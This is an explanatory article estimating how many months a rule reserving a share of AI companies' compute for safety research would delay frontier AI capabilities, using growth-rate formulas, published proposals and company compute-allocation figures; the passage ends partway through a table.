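# How much frontier AI progress a safety-compute rule would cost, estimated from training compute growth

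## The rules and the question they raise

A safety-compute floor is a rule that sets the minimum share of an AI company's computing power that must go to safety research. Researchers and at least one state legislator proposed such rules in 2026, mostly to slow the development of the most capable AI systems while people learn to control them. The rules raise the question of how much later each level of capability would arrive if a company had to move part of its computing power to safety research. Estimating that delay in months takes only a few inputs, but researchers have measured some of them far better than others. An estimate of the delay can't settle whether the extra safety is worth the wait.

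### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. One can count it in chips or in the arithmetic operations they perform (FLOP, for floating-point operations). To train a model, a developer runs it over a lot of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time to reduce its errors. More operations allow more parameters, more data, or more practice on tasks that a program can grade, and errors have tended to fall in a fairly regular way as the number of operations has grown. The link is loose for any one model, since a company with better methods or cleaner data can get more out of the same chips. Across many models, it is strong enough that the blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, expects a lasting cap on training runs to slow progress, even though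 it would not directly limit the search for better methods.

Training uses only part of a company's compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides that compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running a finished model to answer questions or write code, which is called inference. Capability research is the work of building more capable models, which includes looking for better ways to train them. Safety research aims to reduce the harm that models might do. Gan's reference case gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. These shares are round assumptions, and real companies will differ.

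All three uses draw on the same chips, so the rule's effect on progress depends on which use gives up compute. If the compute comes from serving customers, capability research keeps its share and, in Gan's model, every capability arrives on its original date, but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, the whole frontier slows. A rule that only sets a minimum for safety research leaves that choice to the company. The quantity to watch is therefore capability compute, meaning all the compute a company uses to make models more capable, from small experiments to the large final training run behind a released model. The final run is only about 10 percent of research and development compute, by felipecalerof's estimate.

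### The AI Futures Project's floors

The proposal with the most detail on a safety floor is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The group spent most of a week working out what domestic rules might look like and calls the results tentative.

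Its central option sets two minimums. A company would have to use at least, say, 70 percent of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent on published safety research, though it could also donate the safety share to outside safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The customer minimum alone would be enough to slow the frontier, as the group admits in a footnote. It recommends both because customers bring in revenue, which makes the rule easier for companies to bear, and because the safety minimum directs some of the freed compute toward reducing the risk.

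The AI Futures Project's plan is unusual in requiring publication. Auditors would check whether a company had released its code and results, which is simpler than the obvious approach of deciding whether each project counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would make those decisions badly, because the company knows far more about its own work and because most research is probably a mixture of safety and capabilities. It argues that companies would have little reason to run capability experiments on this compute, since they would fund them alone and then share the findings with every competitor, and that outsiders could spot the worst cases if a company tried.

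However, a company that must release everything will keep its best production code out of the safety experiments, so researchers may end up studying a system unlike the one they worry about. The group would therefore allow some exceptions that auditors approve in advance, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could appeal for more redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records throughout and would be instructed to make sure that any progress in capabilities is still made public.

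The incentive is probably a bit weaker than this reasoning suggests. A company that publishes a finding still has it first and can combine it with private code. The AI Futures Project allows for some spillover, meaning capability gains from safety work. In its modelling, the safety compute does as much for capabilities as a further 5 percent of compute would. It also describes an alternative that it considers competitive with its own scheme. Auditors would confirm that the compute goes to safety research, estimate what the company would gain by building any capability insights into its best models, and adjust the floor accordingly. This alternative doesn't require publication, but it brings back much of the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

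The customer floor also has a loophole. A company could sell inference to an outside firm, have that firm use it to generate training data, and take the data back. The inference would count as customer service, though in effect it would be capability research. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data, and that auditors with wide internal access check that they comply.

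The AI Futures Project is confident about imposing the full floors only at roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. For now, the group wants pilots with a safety floor between 5 and 20 percent. A floor could start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies actually used all of it for capabilities, and rise to 25 percent once the publication rules seemed to work. The group has also tested the full floors in its own forecasting model. It concedes that a constant share adds most of the extra time at fairly low levels of capability, where it thinks extra time is less valuable.

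### Other shares, and what lawmakers have proposed

The idea of a fixed share is older than the pacing debate. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to one safety programme, and Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of a budget is hard to compare with a quarter of compute, because the budget includes salaries and leaves out the chips that serve customers, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research. As a rough conversion, suppose the third applied to research compute under Gan's split, which gives research of both kinds 55 percent of the chips. Safety would then get about 18 percent of all compute, and capability research would fall from 50 percent to about 37, a cut of 27 percent.

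Much deeper cuts have also been discussed. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which pacing cuts capability research from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, with 51 percent serving customers. They focus mainly on how to check such figures. Each company would log every workload in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour), with enough detail to classify it. They argue that this basic log would not be reliable if companies had a strong motive to cheat, but that additional measures could hold the error to around 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is tolerable for a 25 percent safety floor but a serious problem for a rule that leaves only 5 percent to capability research. Some disclosure has begun without any law requiring it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development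 inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers its compute allocation as one of three public measures of its pace.

The official proposal closest to a safety floor is the Frontier AI Safety Act from California State Senator Josh Becker. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and submit to independent verification. The article doesn't give the percentage or specify whether "research" means money, staff or compute, which could produce quite different cuts.

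California's executive branch has proposed restricting how AI is used in AI research. In November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended limits on the use of AI to design AI and a duty to disclose how much compute goes to automating AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). The podcast host Wiblin, who supports the plan, adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute and that the state could cap the fraction spent on AIs doing AI research. Such a cap would limit one use of compute without setting a minimum for safety. A company could comply by giving the same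 chips to human researchers for ordinary capability experiments, which would remove much of the expected delay.

Wiblin also points out that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra left the cap out when he listed the parts of the plan he welcomed, and that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. AI systems may be doing much more of the research by then, which matters for the estimate.

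Other American proposals rely less on shares of compute. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes giving companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest work once automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. According to the summary on Capitol Releases, the federal FRONTIER Act relies on published safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports.

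### How a share rule differs from other brakes

A share rule fixes how a company divides its compute, so capability compute still grows as the company buys chips, but from a lower level. A pause temporarily stops all improvement of frontier models. The AI Futures Project treats it as the extreme case of its customer floor, with 100 percent of compute serving customers. A cap on training runs limits the size of each run but doesn't restrict the experiments around it. A tax on compute raises its price and lets each company decide how much to use, so, as felipecalerof observes, the tax slows companies less as they become willing to pay more.

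Compute can keep growing very fast under a share rule. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months. If safety gets a constant 5 percent, the number of chips for safety also doubles every six months, as does the number left for capability research.

### Growth, orders of magnitude and effective compute

Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by about the same factor each year. A company that starts with 1 unit of compute and multiplies it by 5 every year has 5 units after one year, 25 after two and 125 after three. The ratio stays the same even though the yearly additions grow from 4 to 20 to 100. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal steps. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so the logarithm of the company's compute rises by 1.61 every year. That yearly step is the growth rate, written *g*.

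An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and ln 10 = 2.30. If a company's training compute grows fivefold a year (ln 5 = 1.61), it grows tenfold in 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

A logarithmic scale suits the subject because capability seems to depend on ratios of compute. Going from 10 units to 100 appears to produce roughly the same sort of gain as going from 100 to 1,000, whereas adding 90 units to 1,000 would make little difference. On this scale, a given percentage cut is also the same size for a small company as for a large one. Losing 25 percent multiplies compute by 0.75, which lowers its natural logarithm by 0.29, or about an eighth of an order of magnitude.

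Counting operations misses part of the progress, because methods and data improve too. Algorithmic progress is improvement that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a new model is trained with 4 times as many operations as the old one, and its method needs half as many operations for the same result, its effective compute is 8 times as large. On the logarithmic scale the two gains add, with 1.39 from operations and 0.69 from the method.

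Operations account for two thirds of the growth in that example, but freezing compute could have removed more than two thirds. If developers found the better method through experiments that needed more chips, a freeze would also have removed some of the method's gain.

### The inputs, and a 25 percent cut

The estimate depends on four inputs. The first is the size of the cut, *d*, which is the fraction by which a rule lowers capability compute below what it would have been on the same date. The second is the growth rate of compute, because a company whose compute grows quickly makes up the cut sooner. The third is the compute-driven share, the fraction of growth in effective compute that would disappear if compute stopped growing. The smaller this share, the less a cut slows progress. The fourth is how much the search for better methods slows when researchers have fewer chips to experiment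 with, and whether that changes once AI systems do most of the searching.

A useful example is a 25 percent cut in compute for capability research (*d* = 0.25). Under Gan's split, this lowers capability research from 50 to 37.5 percent of all compute. If customers keep their 45 percent, safety research rises from 5 to 17.5 percent, which is within the range the AI Futures Project suggests for pilots and close to the rough translation of the one-third call. The cut is mild compared with the group's full floors, which would leave capability research with 5 percent.

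## The basic calculation from a cut in compute to months of delay

Suppose a company has 100 units of capability compute today, and that this amount grows fivefold every year. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports this growth rate for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. The company would have 500 units in a year. If a safety-compute floor takes away 25 percent, the company has 75 units today and will have 375 in a year. A model that needs 500 units then has to wait until compute grows by a further factor of 500/375, or 1.33, which takes about 2.1 months at fivefold annual growth.

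A more distant model is delayed by the same amount. One that needs 2,500 units would have arrived after two years. At that point the company has only 1,875 units, so it is again short by a factor of 1.33 and needs 2.1 months to catch up.

### The formula

Call the company's capability compute today *C*₀ and the amount that some future model needs *C*\*. Compute grows at the rate *g*, so without the rule the company reaches *C*\* at the time *t*₁ that satisfies

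*C*₀ e^(*g t*₁) = *C*\*

With the rule, only the fraction 1 − *d* remains, and the company reaches the same amount at a later time *t*₂:

(1 − *d*) *C*₀ e^(*g t*₂) = *C*\*

The left-hand sides must be equal, so *C*₀ cancels and leaves (1 − *d*) e^(*g*(*t*₂ − *t*₁)) = 1. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

delay in years = *t*₂ − *t*₁ = −ln(1 − *d*) / *g*

The minus sign makes the delay positive, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. For the 25 percent cut, the delay is 0.288 / 1.609 = 0.179 years, or 2.1 months. The delay depends only on the cut and the growth rate, not on the company's starting compute or the size of the future model. The table applies the formula to other cuts at the same growth rate.

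| Cut in capability compute (*d*) | Factor the company must make up | Delay at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.01 | about 2 days |
| 10 percent | 1.11 | 0.8 months |
| 25 percent | 1.33 | 2.1 months |
| One third | 1.5 | 3.0 months |
| 50 percent | 2 | 5.2 months |
| 80 percent | 5 | 12 months |
| 96 percent | 25 | 24 months |

The 50 percent row serves as a check, since losing half of the compute always delays progress by exactly one doubling time. For small cuts, each percentage point adds a little over two days. Later points add more because each one removes a larger fraction of the remaining compute. Raising the cut from 95 to 96 percent removes a fifth of the company's remaining capability compute and adds about seven weeks.

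The delay is inversely proportional to *g*. If compute only quadrupled each year, as in Gan's scenario, the 25 percent cut would delay progress by 2.5 months.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that growth is constant, that the share is constant, and that capability depends only on compute. But growth only has to be constant while the company catches up. If growth slows in three years, models due before then are delayed by 2.1 months and models due afterwards by more.

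A constant share means the rule takes the same fraction of compute every year, and the company would otherwise have kept the same split between uses. Companies do change their split, however. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a lab whose total stock of chips grows more slowly could still increase its training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger fraction of the stock. A company under a safety floor could similarly take compute from its experiments to protect the next final training run, and that model might then arrive on time. But the company would have fewer new methods to put into the models that followed.

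The assumption about capability is the most doubtful, because methods also improve through people's ideas and better data. But it does allow for better methods if they come from compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model of this kind, where capability depends on effective compute and the only input to better methods is experiment compute. In that model, a constant cut eventually leaves the company with less algorithmic progress as well as less training compute. But algorithmic progress was also adding to the yearly growth in the same proportion, so the delay again settles at −ln(1 − *d*) / *g*.

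The formula works regardless of how much capability a unit of compute adds, as long as more compute adds more capability. Diminishing returns don't change the delay if they apply evenly. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), for example, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability. On a logarithmic scale, this halves both the loss from a cut in compute and the growth that makes up for it, so the delay stays the same.

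The formula also simplifies timing. It ties capability to the compute a company has at that moment, so the full delay applies from the first day of the rule. In Gan's model, capability builds up month by month from past research, and a cut takes a while to have its full effect. If capability instead depended on all the compute a company had ever spent on it, a 25 percent cut at fivefold growth would delay a model due one year after the rule began by 1.8 months. The delay would be close to the full 2.1 months by the end of the second year.

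The two-month figure is best treated as a reference value, which the evidence on each of the four inputs can raise or lower.

### How large a cut a given delay needs

A regulator may start from the delay it wants and ask how much compute the rule has to remove. Rearranging the formula gives

*d* = 1 − e^(−*g* × delay)

When training compute grows fivefold a year, a 55 percent cut in compute causes a six-month delay. An 80 percent cut causes a one-year delay, because it leaves the company with a fifth of its compute, which is what it had a year earlier. A 96 percent cut causes a two-year delay, because it leaves the company with one twenty-fifth of its compute.

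Under Gan's split, capability research normally gets half of a company's compute. The one-year delay would require cutting that share to 10 percent, and the two-year delay would require cutting it to 2 percent. The AI Futures Project's full safety floors, which leave at most 5 percent for capability research, fall between the two. The pilots the group suggests for now, with safety floors of 5 to 20 percent, would cause a delay of much less than a year on this calculation.

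Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives the same relation for a different purpose. If a lab starts its capability research late, its compute has grown in the meantime, so it can follow its original path exactly with a smaller share of its chips. A lab that starts τ months late needs its original share multiplied by e^(−*g*τ), with *g* per month. Gan calls this the replay identity. In his scenario compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late needs one eighth of its compute for research that would have taken one half a year earlier. That is a 75 percent cut for a one-year delay, compared with 80 percent at fivefold growth.

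The lab in Gan's example waits only at the start, so every later milestone arrives exactly a year late, even though capability in his model accumulates from past research. He uses the identity to show that a lab could spend the first months entirely on safety research and then follow its original development path with chips left over.

### Why progress doesn't slow by 25 percent

A constant 25 percent cut in compute delays a model due in one year and a model due in three years by the same 2.1 months. If the cut slowed progress by 25 percent instead, the first model would take 16 months and the second would take four years, and the delay would keep growing for as long as the rule lasted.

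The cut lowers the logarithm of capability compute once, by 0.29. The logarithm then keeps rising by 1.61 a year, as before, because three quarters of a quantity that grows fivefold also grows fivefold. The rule therefore produces a level shift, a one-time setback after which progress resumes at its old rate. To slow growth by a quarter, a rule would have to limit the growth of capability compute to about 3.3 times a year instead of 5. The company would then be 33 percent below its original path after one year, 55 percent after two and 70 percent after three.

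The mistaken view does hold for a company whose compute isn't growing. If a project needs a fixed amount of computation and the company permanently loses a quarter of its chips, the project takes a third longer, so a one-year project finishes four months late. Compute growth reduces that delay to about two months.

A level shift doesn't make existing models worse. When the rule begins, the company's capability compute drops to what it was 2.1 months earlier, then grows at the usual pace. The company still owns all of its chips, so when it reaches a given level of capability, it has a third more total compute than it would have had at that level without the rule. Gan makes the same point about labs that slow down or pause, since installed compute keeps growing regardless. The 2.1-month delay therefore applies while the rule is in force. If the government lifted the rule, the company could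 return the diverted chips to capability research and recover much of the lost time.

### What does lower the rate of progress

A safety share that rises every year would lower the growth rate of capability compute. Starting from Gan's split, holding that growth to three quarters of its normal rate would require capability research to fall from 50 percent of the company's compute to 33 percent after one year, 22 percent after two and 15 percent after three. If customers kept their 45 percent, safety research would rise from 5 percent to 22, then 33, then 40. After six years capability research would have less than 5 percent, so a regulator could keep this up for a few years at most before the rule became almost a ban.

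Phasing in a fixed floor has a similar effect for a limited time. If the 25 percent cut arrives evenly over two years, the natural logarithm of capability compute rises by 2.93 in that period instead of 3.22. Growth is about 9 percent slower on the logarithmic scale, so compute multiplies by 4.3 a year instead of 5. Once the phase-in ends, growth returns to its old rate and the delay stays at 2.1 months. Anyone measuring progress during those two years could easily mistake the phase-in for a permanent slowdown.

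The growth rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to a share rule. In an article on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting model, because companies have to build larger data centres and eventually new chip factories. Using figures from mid-2025, it estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year. Simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and longer lead times delay it to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be smaller, perhaps four extra months per tenfold increase.

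Whitfill and colleagues calculate how such a slowdown would affect capability. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, they estimate that models that complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

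The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress toward it happens during the years of slow growth. A constant 25 percent cut would delay both milestones by 2.1 months. The dates are fairly uncertain, since the forecast extends a trend from 2019 to 2025 in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. The experimental support is also thin. Within two families of models that share the same methods, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive.

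### The case of a tax on AI chips

People were making the argument about level shifts well before anyone proposed a safety-compute floor. In December 2022, readers of the forum post *Updating my AI timelines* discussed whether regulation could delay advanced AI. One participant thought taxing GPUs would have a fairly straightforward effect. Another asked what level of tax would cause even a one-year delay, and nobody had a figure. The respondent said it depended greatly on the unknown rate of algorithmic progress, and put the chance of much harsher controls, which would cut the largest actors' effective compute by more than 99 percent, at over 10 percent.

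Another commenter argued that even a worldwide surtax of 100 percent on AI chips would delay progress by only months, because effective compute was doubling more than once a year. Someone who had first hoped that slowing hardware and algorithms together would multiply the effect then saw that the tax would shift the growth curve to the right without making it less steep.

The formula supports the commenter. A 100 percent surtax doubles the price of chips, so a company with a fixed budget buys half as many. That delays progress by one doubling time, or 5.2 months if compute grows fivefold a year. The real delay might well be shorter, since chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, the tax wouldn't apply to chips that companies already own, and companies could raise their budgets. It could be longer if the higher price deterred investors. The commenter was also counting effective compute,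 which grows faster than compute alone. Whether this shortens the delay depends on how much improvements in algorithms also require chips. Another participant noted that they do require them to some extent, because more hardware allows more experiments.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the surtax needed for a one-year delay. Companies would have to buy a fifth as many chips, so with fixed budgets the price would have to rise fivefold, which is a surtax of 400 percent. A two-year delay would take a surtax of 2,400 percent. A 99 percent cut in compute, like the one in the discussion, would delay progress by about 2.9 years. One commenter in the thread thought that a delay of only a few months would still be quite helpful, and that a government could probably design a tax with a longer effect if delay were its explicit goal.

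Such a tax would have to keep rising. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. If a government raised its tax just fast enough to cancel that gain, and companies' budgets grew as before, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year instead of 5. The growth rate would be a quarter lower for as long as the tax kept rising, and after five years the surtax would be above 600 percent.

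## How far a rule cuts capability compute

A safety floor sets the minimum share of compute for safety research, but the delay formula uses the cut in capability compute. In Gan's split, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. A 25 percent floor could cut this company's capability compute by 40 percent, by 21 percent or not at all, depending on where the extra safety compute comes from.

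### From the floor to the cut

The company has to move 20 more percentage points of its compute to safety research. If all 20 come from capability research, its share falls from 50 to 30 percent, a cut of 40 percent. If capability research and customers lose the same proportion, their combined share falls from 95 to 75 percent. Capability research then gets 39.5 percent of compute, a cut of 21 percent. If all 20 points come from customers, capability research loses nothing and customers lose 44 percent of their compute.

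In general, let *f* be the floor, *s* the share that safety research already has, *x* the share of capability research, and *p* the fraction of the extra safety compute that comes out of capability research. Then

*d* = *p* (*f* − *s*) / *x*

A floor *f* at or below the current safety share *s* doesn't cut capability compute. If capability research and customers lose compute in proportion to what they now use, *p* equals *x* / (1 − *s*), so *x* cancels and the cut is (*f* − *s*) / (1 − *s*). The only thing one then needs to know about the company is how much of its compute already goes to safety research.

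If compute grows fivefold a year, the three cases delay progress by 3.8 months, 1.8 months and zero. Fourfold growth would only raise the longest delay to 4.4 months, so for this floor the source of the compute matters more than the growth rate.

Different rules can produce the 25 percent cut used as the example. A 17.5 percent safety floor does so if all the added safety compute comes from capability research. A 25 percent floor does so if capability research supplies 12.5 of the 20 added percentage points, and a floor of about 29 percent does so if customers and capability research lose compute in proportion to their current shares. A minimum share for customers removes most of the company's choice about where the added safety compute comes from. Under the AI Futures Project's full floors, this company's capability research would keep at most 5 percent of total compute, a 90 percent cut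 that means a delay of about 17 months.

### How companies divide their compute

Outsiders know roughly how much computing power the companies have, but less about how they use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five frontier developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The announcement breaks down compute by use only for OpenAI. In 2025, about half went to research and development and half to inference, while research and development had a larger share in 2024.

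Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI's research share was about three quarters in that earlier year. If the two figures are comparable, the share fell by about 25 points in a year without any rule, which is more than a 25 percent safety floor would move it. Estimating how far a rule would cut capability compute therefore requires forecasting what OpenAI would have done anyway, and last year's split may be a poor forecast.

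The best evidence on Anthropic is the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026, a document US companies file before selling shares to the public. From it, Gan calculates that paying customers used at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more covers research, free users and Anthropic's own use of its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts free users at no more than $640 million of an $8.95 billion bill, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, paying customers had taken up to 44 percent, so Anthropic's split has been moving toward research while OpenAI's moved away from it.

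These are shares of dollars, not of chips or operations. Internal use could include staff writing emails as well as agents running experiments, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the filing how it decides the split. According to Tom's Hardware, the company shares one pool of compute across all workloads.

The only published measurement of compute for safety research is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate is a weak basis for a rule because it covers a single week and, as Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that the company considers the figure conservative, because when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted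 it as capability work. Soni also gives a safety share of 12 percent for research that AI systems carry out themselves. But EconoTimes interprets the 12 percent as the share of research compute that AI-driven work used, so the figure is best left out of the calculation.

At Anthropic, 6 percent of research compute is about 4 percent of all compute, not far from the 5 percent Gan assumes. The table applies a 25 percent floor to three splits. The OpenAI row uses Anthropic's 6 percent because OpenAI's safety share isn't public. The Anthropic row treats all internal use as research.

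| Split (capability / safety / customers) | Cut and delay if research pays | Cut and delay if both lose in proportion | Customers' loss if they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's assumption (50 / 5 / 45) | 40 percent, 3.8 months | 21 percent, 1.8 months | 44 percent |
| OpenAI, 2025 (47 / 3 / 50) | 47 percent, 4.7 months | 23 percent, 1.9 months | 44 percent |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (62 / 4 / 34) | 34 percent, 3.1 months | 22 percent, 1.8 months | 62 percent |

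The same floor slows progress less at a research-heavy company if the compute comes out of research, because 21 points are a smaller fraction of 62 than of 50. It hurts that company's customers more if the compute is taken from them instead. The proportional case hardly changes from row to row, as the formula implies.

### Who gives up the compute

Taking the compute from customers would be expensive for a company that faces only a safety floor. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving costs. But Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so it could raise prices and recover part of the loss.

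However, Anthropic already turns some of that demand away. The company describes itself in its filing as "first and foremost a research lab", and Gan infers that it values a unit of compute more for research than for the revenue it would earn from customers. Part of that research value comes from staying ahead of rivals, and a rule that binds every company equally might reduce that part.

If a company is content with its current split, taking a little compute from either use should do about the same harm. Each further cut to the same use does more harm, so the company would probably take some from both. It might cut free access first, which accounts for at most 7 percent of Anthropic's compute, a third of the 21 points that a 25 percent floor would require. The proportional case, with a delay of just under two months, seems a fair central guess for a floor without a customer minimum. But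 no company has yet had to make this choice, and one that saw itself in a close race might well protect its research.

The estimate of zero in the customer-funded case also leaves out lost revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Losing a tenth of its revenue would have more than tripled that loss if costs had stayed the same. A company in that position may order fewer chips for later years, which would slow the growth of capability compute as well as lower its level. Gan's model holds the stock of compute fixed, which he lists as one of its limitations.

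Gan asks which source a regulator should prefer, which is a different question from the company's. His paper is a single-author preprint, and its parameters are assumptions or judgements borrowed from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of its output. The paper is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for its exact numbers.

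The model covers a takeoff period, which starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outdoes top human experts at almost all cognitive work. This period lasts 18 months in the main scenario. For each source of safety compute, Gan compares how much catastrophe risk the extra safety research removes with how much service customers lose. If the compute comes from customers, they get less inference during the takeoff period. They also lose service if it comes from capability research, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research releases once the period ends.

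Whether safety research should take compute from capability research depends on how much of that released compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95 percent at the end of the takeoff period. They then lose a lot from every month of delay, so the compute for safety research should come from their share. If they can't use more than the 45 percent they started with, they lose little from delay, and some of the compute should come from capability research. The break-even point in Gan's baseline is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period.

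Two constant splits work best. The first leaves capability research at 50 percent of compute, gives safety 14.8 percent and cuts customers to 35.2 percent, so no capability is delayed. The second leaves customers at 45 percent, gives safety 14.3 percent and cuts capability research to 40.7 percent, which delays the latest milestone by 1.2 months. Both limit customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. A regulator willing to let customers lose more than about 30 percent should take compute from capability research, even if customers could use all the released compute, because each unit taken from customers hurts them more the less they have left.

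Two other assumptions can reverse the answer, and the first is how quickly extra service loses value. Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of service, so doubling the service raises its value by 41 percent. If doubling raised it by only 19 percent, the safety compute should come from capability research in both cases. If doubling raised it by 68 percent, the compute should come from customer service in both. Gan cites short-run estimates of how demand for AI output responds to price, which point strongly toward the lower figure, though demand may respond more over a longer period.

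The other assumption is the share of compute that goes to research. A percentage point of compute is a smaller fraction of a large research programme, so taking it causes less delay. In Gan's model, if capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, it is better to take the compute from research, regardless of how much customers can use. He argues that Anthropic is above that line because its 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of compute going to uses other than paying customers, though he concedes that free users and internal use make the research share less clear. Removing free users leaves 66 percent, and removing the 6 percent of research compute that goes to safety leaves 62. That is a lower bound on capability research and internal use combined, so the share for capability research alone could be above or below 64 percent.

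### A percentage of which compute

OpenAI's pledge shows how much depends on what a percentage refers to. The 20 percent, meant for four years of research on controlling AI much smarter than people, covered only compute secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

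Twenty percent of the first figure is about 20,600 H100-equivalents, which is 1.2 percent of the last. If OpenAI's fleet tripled in 2026, in line with its planned spending, the same chips would make up 0.4 percent of it. These numbers are approximate because the fleet was probably smaller in July 2023 than at the end of the year, and "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

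The effect on progress shrinks in the same way. If capability research had used half the fleet and given up the whole pledged amount, its compute would have been cut by 40 percent at the end of 2023 and by 2.4 percent two years later. The delay would have fallen from 3.8 months to five days. To keep safety research at 20 percent of the fleet, OpenAI would have needed about 350,000 H100-equivalents for it by the end of 2025.

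Even the smaller commitment didn't last. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, OpenAI dissolved the team that was to receive the compute, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get the compute it needed.

Some proposals, like the planned California bill, set safety's share as a percentage of research rather than of all compute. In Gan's split, capability and safety research together use 55 percent of all compute. If a company had to give safety 25 percent of that, and met the rule by moving compute within research, safety would get 13.75 percent of all compute. Capability research would fall from 50 to 41.25 percent, a cut of 17.5 percent and a delay of 1.4 months. If the rule instead required 25 percent of all compute for safety, and the added compute still came from capability research, the delay would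 be 3.8 months.

It isn't obvious what "all compute" means for Google and Meta, because their AI labs belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips and use many of them for cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, largely because outsiders don't know how Google allocates its chips. A safety floor set as a share of the lab's compute could require more than twice as many chips at the top of that range as at the bottom, and a floor set as a share of the parent company's compute would require even more.

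How far a rule cuts capability compute also depends on the unit auditors use. If they count GPU-hours, as Dean and Larsen propose, a company could meet a floor with its oldest and slowest chips unless the log adjusted for chip type. Counting in H100-equivalents or operations would mostly prevent this.

### Capability gains from safety research

Compute moved from capability research to safety can still improve capabilities. For instance, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning may make the model both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project assumes that a 25 percent safety share adds as much to capabilities as 5 percentage points of capability research, or a fifth as much per unit of compute. This is a round number, and the group gives no measurement to support it.

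Applying the same ratio to Gan's split requires counting spillover from the existing safety research too. Before the rule, the company has 50 points of capability research and 1 point of spillover, or 51 in total. If the compute to meet the 25 percent floor comes from capability research, the company has 30 points of capability research and 5 of spillover, or 35 in total. The effective cut is therefore 31 percent rather than 40. The table gives the other cases at fivefold growth.

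| Who gives up the 20 points | Delay without spillover | Delay with spillover |
|---|---|---|
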